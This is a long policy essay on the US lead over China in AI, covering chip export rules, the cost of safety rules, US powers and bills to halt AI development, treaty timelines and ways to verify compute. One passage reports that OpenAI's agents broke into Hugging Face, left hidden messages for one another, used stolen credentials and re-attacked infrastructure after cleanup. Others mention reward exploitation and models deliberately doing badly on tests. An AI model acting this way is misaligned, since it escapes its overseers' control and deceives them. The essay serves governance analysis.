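In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Commerce Department introduced case-by-case licence reviews in January.

Large sales of H200s to China could have changed the balance. If China has 12% of a world stock equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, it has the equivalent of about 2 million, and a million H200s would increase that by half. But Chinese companies have ordered few. Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips, and they could rent newer American ones abroad.

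The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that second route. It requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing than about 750 H100s. At the efficiency of typical training runs, that many chips could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in 2025, in five to six months. The same chips would take more than 50 years to complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

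Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two other changes. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Singapore and Malaysia were the main smuggling routes that Alexander named. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not subject to the controls, which should make it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so it has support beyond the Commerce Department.

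US policy is now rather inconsistent. A Chinese company may be able to buy H200s and install them at home, where US officials can't see how it uses them, but it has trouble renting the same chips in Malaysia. The rule could still slow Chinese AI developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has already postponed GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year and may have to delay it into 2027.

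These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and the rule is only weeks old. In the earlier example of a single developer that is two months behind on release day, the average lag is five months if it releases a model every six months and eight months if it releases one a year. If the forecasts are right, the rule would therefore add roughly three months to the average American lead, unless other Chinese companies filled the gap or Beijing approved large orders of H200s.

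### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimates how much of the lead American safety rules would use up. He starts from the claim that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. He then adds up what the main safety bills of 2025 would require of the largest companies: publishing their safety policies and their rules for how models behave, protecting whistleblowers, testing whether models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and reporting dangerous results to the government.

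He estimates that two non-profits that already run such tests have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a large company. If training GPT-6 costs $25–75 billion, testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would add more, and suggested a total of 1%. He thinks the next set of demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. With that 2% added, the United States could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

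If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 12–24 months, as his figures suggest, and equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, a rule that raises costs by a fraction f sets the United States back by log₁₀(1 + f) × 12–24 months.

| Measure | Cost in lead time |
|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate for safety demands (1–2%) | 2–6 days |
| Rules ten times as expensive as he expects (10%) | 15–30 days |
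| Monitoring that adds 20% to compute costs | 1–2 months |
| Ten separate rules that each add 10% | 5–10 months |
| Six-month stop by the US alone | Up to 6 months |

The formula doesn't include the size of the American advantage, so a 2% rule causes the same delay of a few days whether the United States has ten times China's compute or only twice. But the delay matters more when the lead is small.

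Alexander seems to overestimate how much time the US compute advantage is worth. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth as much compute to train as GPT-5. Yet it appeared less than seven months after o3, the first American model to reach its level. If a sixteenfold difference in compute is worth only about seven months, each safety rule would set the United States back by even less time than the table shows, but the compute advantage would also give it a shorter lead.

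A more serious problem is that the estimate treats safety mainly as an expense. A company can pay for more testers, but if it must wait two weeks for approval before each large training run, it loses two weeks however much money it has, which is already more than the 2–6 days in the table. Baidu's six-month security review would have set Baidu back as much as a full stop if it had paused all its research in the meantime, but tests that run alongside other work might cause almost no delay.

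Safety work also takes more compute now than when Alexander wrote. If a company applied OpenAI's new monitoring, which has a 20% compute overhead, to everything it does, it would lose one to two months by his conversion of compute into time. OpenAI chose this monitoring itself, so the delay wouldn't be due to regulation, but the monitoring is probably a better guide to what serious precautions require than the reporting rules of 2025.

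Alexander doubts that safety rules would shorten the lead at all. Some rules require companies to protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. For anyone worried about China, a rule that slowed US companies by six days but prevented the theft of one frontier model would be well worth the delay.

He also points out that chip exports matter far more. Before the H200 decision, officials discussed selling China a newer Nvidia chip. On IFP's figures, this would have cut the ratio of new US compute to new Chinese compute from between 10 and 30 to about 2. If the ratio of the two countries' total compute fell from 10 to 2, the US would lose 8–17 months of its lead by Alexander's exchange rate. Some people who oppose safety rules because of China have supported such sales.

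Even so, if the United States stopped alone, it would lose up to a month of its lead every month, and its larger stock of chips wouldn't help unless it used them. The loss could be smaller if China depends on American advances. If China moved at half speed without them, a six-month stop would shorten the lead by three months. But China could keep copying existing models for a while, so its progress would slow only gradually.

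### How many months could be spent

The table shows how long the United States could stop work under each estimate and still be at least two months ahead when it resumes, if China carried on at its previous pace.

| Estimate | Lead in months | Months it could spend |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 2 | 0 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 | 2 |
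| UK institute, hacking by GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | 2–5 |
| thezvi, Kimi K3 | 6 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 5 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 6 |
| Alexander, from compute alone | 12–24 | 10–22 |

Alexander's range deserves the least weight here, because Chinese models have done better than their compute would suggest. Raschka's first figure is too pessimistic for planning, because it measures China's best open-weight model when it compared most favorably. The hard and private tests come closest to measuring the capabilities that would justify a pause, and they suggest a lead of about four to eight months. That leaves two to six usable months, although the eight-month estimate predates Kimi K3.

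Even a two-month lead would leave ample time for all the safety demands that Alexander considered, or for the two-week training pause that OpenAI took in the summer. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner describes would fit only if the lead were still at least eight months, as CAISI estimated in May. A halt lasting years would not fit under any of these estimates unless China stopped too.

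## How much time is left and how quickly the US government can step in

A lead of four to eight months helps with safety only if somebody can order a slowdown before dangerous systems arrive. Forecasts of powerful AI range from early 2028 to around 2050, partly because they predict different events. The US government has several ways to delay the release of a model but no clear authority to stop a company from training one.

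### What the forecasts are about

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from December 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI says that, by its own metrics, it reached its easier goal for September 2026, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

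By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calls this "effort", but Kahn treats it as research output, even though an agent can spend a day on an experiment that nobody needed. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers rarely hand over high-level planning to them. A few heavy users probably account for much of the total, since the median researcher spent just over $600 a day on agents while those at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000.

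If people must still do a fifth of the research, it can go at most five times as fast, however many agents the company runs, because that fifth takes as long as before. If agents took over half of that fifth, the limit would rise to ten times. The March 2028 target matters because it concerns the work that agents can't yet do. Doubling the 3.1 agent-workdays might change much less.

*How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) reports a bolder forecast from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026, he saw a 60% chance that an AI model would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve an existing model, provides some evidence of progress. Clark's *Import AI 468* reports that a model from September 2025 scored 9.9%, the best model in March 2026 scored 23.2%, and a system built on Claude Opus 5 has since scored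 44.7%. The human baseline is 51.1%, and Clark expected AI to pass it before the end of 2026. But the standard test gives a system one chip for ten hours, so scoring well on it is still far from designing a frontier model.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

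The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

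| Who | Event | Kind of statement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Company target | March 2028 |
| Clark | AI that can build its own successor | 60% chance | End of 2028 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk", with no number | November 2029 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median, if it happens this century | 2047 |
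| Experts | The same | The same | 2050 |

The rows of this table are consistent with one another. The last two dates are later because those milestones require AI to master every occupation, including the slowest to automate. If there were 100 occupations and AI had a 95% chance of mastering each by some year, the chance that it had mastered them all would be only 0.6% if the chances were independent. They aren't, since one breakthrough would help in many jobs, but the date for all occupations must still be later than the date for a typical one. AI research is only one occupation, and AI companies are trying hardest to automate it. A takeover wouldn't require AI to outperform the best people in every profession either.

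OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and a company's target is weak evidence that the company will meet it. The institute's panel has no model to sell, but it answered before the escapes and break-ins of July. Its milestone is also a poor guide to when the government might need to act, because some dangers arrive much earlier. OpenAI has already released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The month in which the leader reaches a dangerous capability (A in the earlier sum) may already have passed for hacking, but for automated research it could be in 2028 or much later.

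### What the government can do now

Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, says no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and no agency has clear authority to intervene. The government relies on voluntary testing and powers that Congress created for other purposes.

President Trump signed the main measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests to decide which models the order covers. Alberto says developers who take part give the government access for 30 days before public release and become "trusted partners". The White House had considered a formal review, but Trump postponed the signing in late May because he disliked parts of the order, and the version he signed lets companies refuse to take part.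 Even so, the government acted within about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Alberto considers the true cause of the order.

Rep. Don Beyer's office objected that the order creates ways to report a threat but no procedure for dealing with it. If the NSA found a model dangerous on day 20, the order would give officials no power to keep it off the market on day 31.

Officials may have more influence in practice. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes the unpublished rules under the order as a "secret, de facto licensing system". It says the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and took them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. If this account is right, the executive branch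 can hold back a finished model without a new law. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a company could keep using the model in the United States to develop the next one.

The Commerce Department can change export rules quickly. Its November rule on overseas data centres took effect three days after it appeared. But chip controls mainly limit training by foreign companies, and an American developer that already has its chips can keep training.

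The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it wanted limits on what the military could do with Claude and the two sides couldn't agree on terms. That is almost the opposite of stopping a reckless developer. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Such a designation can cost a developer a lot of money, but it doesn't prevent the developer from training or releasing models.

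In October, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

| Tool | Who starts it | How fast | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | The NSA, if the company agrees | 30 days before release | Nothing by itself |
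| Deadline for outside auditors | Super Intelligence Force | Weeks | Nothing by itself |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Days to weeks | Foreign access, and perhaps a whole release |
| Procurement | Defense Secretary and other agency heads | As soon as they decide, with lawsuits afterwards | Government purchases |

None of these tools directly stops an American company from training a model or using it in its own research. This is a serious gap, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, before any release. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training voluntarily in the summer.

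### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to close this gap. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how early the government could step in and how much evidence it would need.

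Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government, would assess the companies. Under the July version, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk had to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model, even if only the company's own staff were using it (*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*).

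The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this design by arguing that detailed technical standards would soon be out of date. Verifiers could raise their expectations as the technology changed, and the Commerce Department would intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. The weakness is that the government must wait for someone to find strong evidence of danger.

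Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials wouldn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. Independent organisations would do the testing. But approval before release comes too late to control what a company does with the model during development. Schiff seems aware of this problem. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for independent monitors inside AI companies.

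The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone inside or outside the companies used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, adds that there would be civil penalties and that the emergency powers are for a "serious and immediate danger".

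| Proposal | Trigger | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A model judged dangerous | Block it, with no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Use or release of a model, or a serious and immediate danger | Set standards, block a release, limit the growth of capabilities and issue emergency orders to halt |

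Hashim and colleagues give a start date only for the SAFE AI Act. Its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

The draft is also the first bill to directly address the pace of AI progress. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how fast they increase the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

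A limit on inputs would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but it would have to be very strict. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a company that trained with the same amount of compute every year would still progress as if its compute had tripled. To limit that progress to the equivalent of a doubling, CAISI would have to make the company cut its training compute by a third every year. If automated research made methods improve tenfold a year, the yearly cut would have to be 80%.

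A limit on capabilities avoids this problem but depends on good tests. CAISI might, for instance, allow a rise of seven points a year on Epoch AI's index, half the recent rate. A developer could appear to comply by making its models do badly on the tests. Actually halving American progress for a year would reduce the lead by up to six months, about as much as the largest recent test-based estimate of the lead would allow.

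Congress has so far done little except write bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. It was still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has backing from both parties, and Maloy is its one Republican sponsor.

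### A law passed in mid-2027

Suppose the SAFE AI Act becomes law on 1 July 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders that summer, about eight months before OpenAI's target date. Measures with an 18-month delay, probably including the limits on growth, would start on 1 January 2029. That would be nine months after OpenAI's target date and just after the end of the period Clark's forecast covers. More than two of Christiano's three years would have passed. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates are right, the government would still have at least 18 years.

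Shortening the delay before the bill takes effect would help more than passing it sooner. With an 18-month delay, the bill would have had to become law by September 2026 to take effect by March 2028. Even if the President signed it today, it would take effect about three months too late.

| Law signed | Emergency orders | Other measures, 18-month delay | Other measures, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
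| January 2027 | January 2027 | July 2028 | July 2027 |
| July 2027 | July 2027 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| January 2028 | January 2028 | July 2029 | July 2028 |

The earlier calculation assumed that the leader would stop in month A. If companies won't stop by choice, someone needs to have the authority by that month to stop them. Counting from December 2026, the law in this example would allow emergency orders from month 7 and the other measures from month 25. If A is 24, the other measures would come one month late. If faster US progress reduces A to 16, they would come nine months late.

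The 18-month delay arises partly because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed requirement for approval before release would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. A six-month deadline could therefore produce rules that nobody can enforce. Congress could avoid some of the delay by paying for staff and testing tools now, before it agrees on the rules. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to test their models itself sooner than it could build a private industry of assessors.

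Illinois will probably act before Congress does. It has passed a law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target. An audit can reveal a danger in time, but someone still needs the power to respond.

### Powers that wait for evidence

Congress could also pass emergency powers now and let officials use them only when specified evidence appears. Congress would then finish the slow work of writing and passing a law before an emergency. Clark compares AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal, and argues that governments should build the brake before they need it. This approach would suit people who disagree about timelines. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, officials might not use the powers against automated research for decades, and developers would lose little in the meantime.

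Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In certain emergencies, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

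An order to shut down is useful only if the company can obey it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they left messages for one another in OpenAI's internal software store. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw the agents had used. The agents then attacked its infrastructure again and took control of part of the store. Clark observes that there was no simple off button. A useful law would therefore require companies to practise shutting systems down, and require checks that they can.

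Anthropic circulated a draft bill that defines much more precisely when the government could step in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

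Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If a law lets the government act in one narrow case, a company can argue that Congress meant to forbid action in all others. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft.

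The word "imminent" causes the most difficulty. A system that had just learned to design its successor might not threaten anyone that week, so the government might have to wait until a much more capable system existed. If automation made research ten times as fast, the 72 hours allowed for reporting would be enough time for a month of progress at the old pace, and a six-week assessment beforehand would be enough for more than a year of progress. For recursive self-improvement, a better trigger would be the capability itself, such as an AI system's ability to complete a whole research project without human help.

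Evidence may also become harder to get as models' written reasoning becomes less reliable. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

Any trigger will produce mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 14 models, and only about a third of them will be dangerous. A stricter standard of proof might flag only 1% of the safe models but miss half of the dangerous ones. Nearly three-quarters of the models it flagged would be dangerous.

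How much evidence the government should need before stopping a project depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. It should demand strong evidence to shut a project down for good, but weaker evidence is enough for a two-week halt that expires unless further tests confirm the danger. A mistaken two-week halt would shorten the lead over China by at most half a month, so a country with two to six months to spare could make that mistake a few times. The lost time would add up if a nervous official kept renewing the halts, so the law should require more evidence for each renewal.

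A government could also use emergency powers against a company it disliked, which is a reasonable fear after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. Published criteria and quick court review would make such abuse harder but slow each order slightly, though a judge could hear the case after the halt had begun.

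Officials may be more likely to do too little than too much. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't. A Commerce Secretary who agreed with him could see good evidence of danger and decide not to act. Congress could guard against this by making the halt automatic when a model crosses a defined threshold and requiring the Secretary to give public reasons for lifting it. The MONITOR Act has a similar rule for releases, which keeps a model off the market until someone approves it. If Congress applied that rule to training, the halt would stay in place when an official did nothing.

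## How long treaties and their verification take

An American law can stop only American companies. Stopping Chinese companies too would require an agreement between governments. Past agreements have usually taken years of talks, then more years before anyone could check that countries were obeying them.

### Nine agreements compared

The table covers nine attempts to control dangerous weapons or chemicals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. SALT I capped American and Soviet nuclear missile launchers, the INF Treaty banned both countries' medium-range ground-launched missiles, and New START capped their long-range nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The dates of first proposal depend partly on judgement, since most of these ideas had earlier versions.

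| Agreement | First proposal | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | Checks began | Talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | June 1946 | Never | Never | Never | No agreement |
| IAEA | December 1953 | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | About 1962 | Under 3 years |
| Partial Test Ban | April 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 (each side's own sensors) | 4 years 9 months |
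| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 | 3 years |
| SALT I | January 1964 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | October 1972 (satellites) | 2 years 6 months |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 13 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1989 (governments' own reports) | 9 months |
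| New START | April 2009 | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 11 months |

For the eight that succeeded, the median time from the start of talks was just under three years to signature and nearly six years to working checks. The 36 months assumed in the earlier calculation is therefore a fair guess for signing an AI treaty, but optimistic for having inspectors at work.

Even these medians make diplomacy look faster than it is, because the table leaves out most failed attempts. In 1996, countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has still not entered into force. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after six years.

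The fastest agreements were negotiated under favorable conditions. New START had only two parties, and both presidents wanted it. It replaced an expiring treaty, so the definitions and trained inspectors already existed. The Montreal Protocol followed the 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. Few companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments settled for a modest first cut that they could tighten later. SALT I went fairly quickly once talks began because both sides could already count missile silos by satellite.

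The Chemical Weapons Convention had none of these advantages. About 40 countries had to agree by consensus on rules that applied to ordinary chemical plants, and then 65 had to ratify the treaty. The INF talks stalled because the Soviet Union walked out in 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe. A deal became possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and accepted inspections on Soviet soil. Those inspections began a month after the treaty took effect. Anthropic's remark that such regimes took decades to build is true only if one counts the satellites and earlier treaties they relied on.

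The Baruch Plan failed over whether international control or disarmament should come first. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work and would give up its bombs only once that system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto over punishments, and was already working on its own bomb. A country far ahead in AI that asked its rival to admit inspectors first would probably meet the same objection.

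### Ten days in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty took more than nine years from first proposal to signature, but the final talks took ten days. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal talks began in 1958 but stalled over underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had finished the text by 25 July.

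The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they took charge of the issue themselves. They also dropped the ban on underground tests, which they could not agree on. The treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. The Americans and British had proposed a similar draft in August 1962, so the negotiators already had a text to work from.

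Reaching agreement quickly meant leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. An AI agreement could be similarly quick if it covered only what governments can already see, such as the construction of very large data centres, but it would not restrict smaller sites or better algorithms.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that extreme threats can bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. After the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council took 17 days to order every country to cut off money for terrorists. But the order had no inspection system, and the test ban that followed the Cuban crisis drew on years of earlier work. Even if a crisis made leaders want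 an agreement at once, they would still have to wait for any monitoring equipment that hadn't been built.

### Counting and locating chips

Baker and colleagues break AI verification into four questions. Did a developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Are known data centres doing anything undeclared? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? A cheat will break whichever rule is easiest to evade, so answering three of these questions well helps little if there is no good way to answer the fourth.

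The first practical step is to count the chips. New ones are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, only three companies make the memory these chips need, and TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors would therefore have only a handful of sites to watch, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

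Existing chips are harder to locate. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has found the buildings for only 15% of them. It searched only for large, visible sites, so a fuller effort would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building. One classifier that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

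Electricity records have the same problem, because looking for smaller data centres means checking many more sites. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. At 20 visits a week, inspectors would need roughly 10 to 30 years to see every site in the larger group.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a maximum size for a training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. The table extends Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed to show how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit.

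| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 33 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

A cluster too small for satellites to spot could break a limit of 10²⁴ in two weeks but would need years to break a limit of 10²⁷. The higher limit is therefore much easier to police, but it allows more dangerous models, especially as algorithms improve. A country that deliberately hid its chips could conceal a larger cluster and break either limit sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

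Trusted servers could also check where chips are. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that the necessary network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years, and that H100s already contain suitable hardware. The method would fail if someone extracted a chip's secret key and used it to answer from another machine.

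*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying verification methods first on American export controls, where they would be useful immediately. Governments would then know how well the methods worked before an international agreement depended on them. But China might well be less willing to accept a system that had started as a tool for denying it chips.

### Inspecting data centres

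Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare its chips with the declared list and install cameras, all of which Ansari rates as usable today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue more generally that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, if nobody can build a tamper-proof meter, inspectors can watch the machines in person. Inspections take a lot of staff, and occasional visits reveal little about what happens between them.

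Inspectors can check that a chip is off much more easily than they can check that it is doing something permitted. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore have chips switched off wherever inspectors could not verify their use, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. A broad shutdown could then start before methods for verifying use were ready. But it would also cut off ordinary customers, so governments would accept it only if they were very frightened. Better verification would let more chips keep running existing models, which would make a halt less disruptive.

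### Checking what a chip has been used for

Training AI models and using them day to day produce different patterns of power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that software analysing these patterns has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works against operators who are.

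In a stronger method, developers commit to a record of their work and inspectors test samples of it. A computer turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data is. The developer hands over the hashes and keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick some hashes at random, the developer produces the matching data, and a trusted computer reruns that part of the work to check whether it gives the declared result.

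*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would create these records for everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device sits on the cables and hashes the traffic. It also rewrites technical details in which an operator could hide information, such as the timing of messages. An optical splitter also copies the outgoing hashes to the developer, so each side can confirm that the device sends nothing else. If a developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

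The device sits at the edge of a data centre and is meant to stop anyone from sending a secretly trained model out through the cables. It can't prevent the training, so it is weak against recursive self-improvement, where a developer may want to use the new model in the same building. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues suggest extra taps between the machines, which could record the training.

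Other devices could measure the chips' electricity use and compare it with the declared work. If a company declared a job that should take 60% of its chips' capacity but the meters showed 95%, it would have to explain the difference. These measurements are imprecise, so small violations within the margin of error could go undetected.

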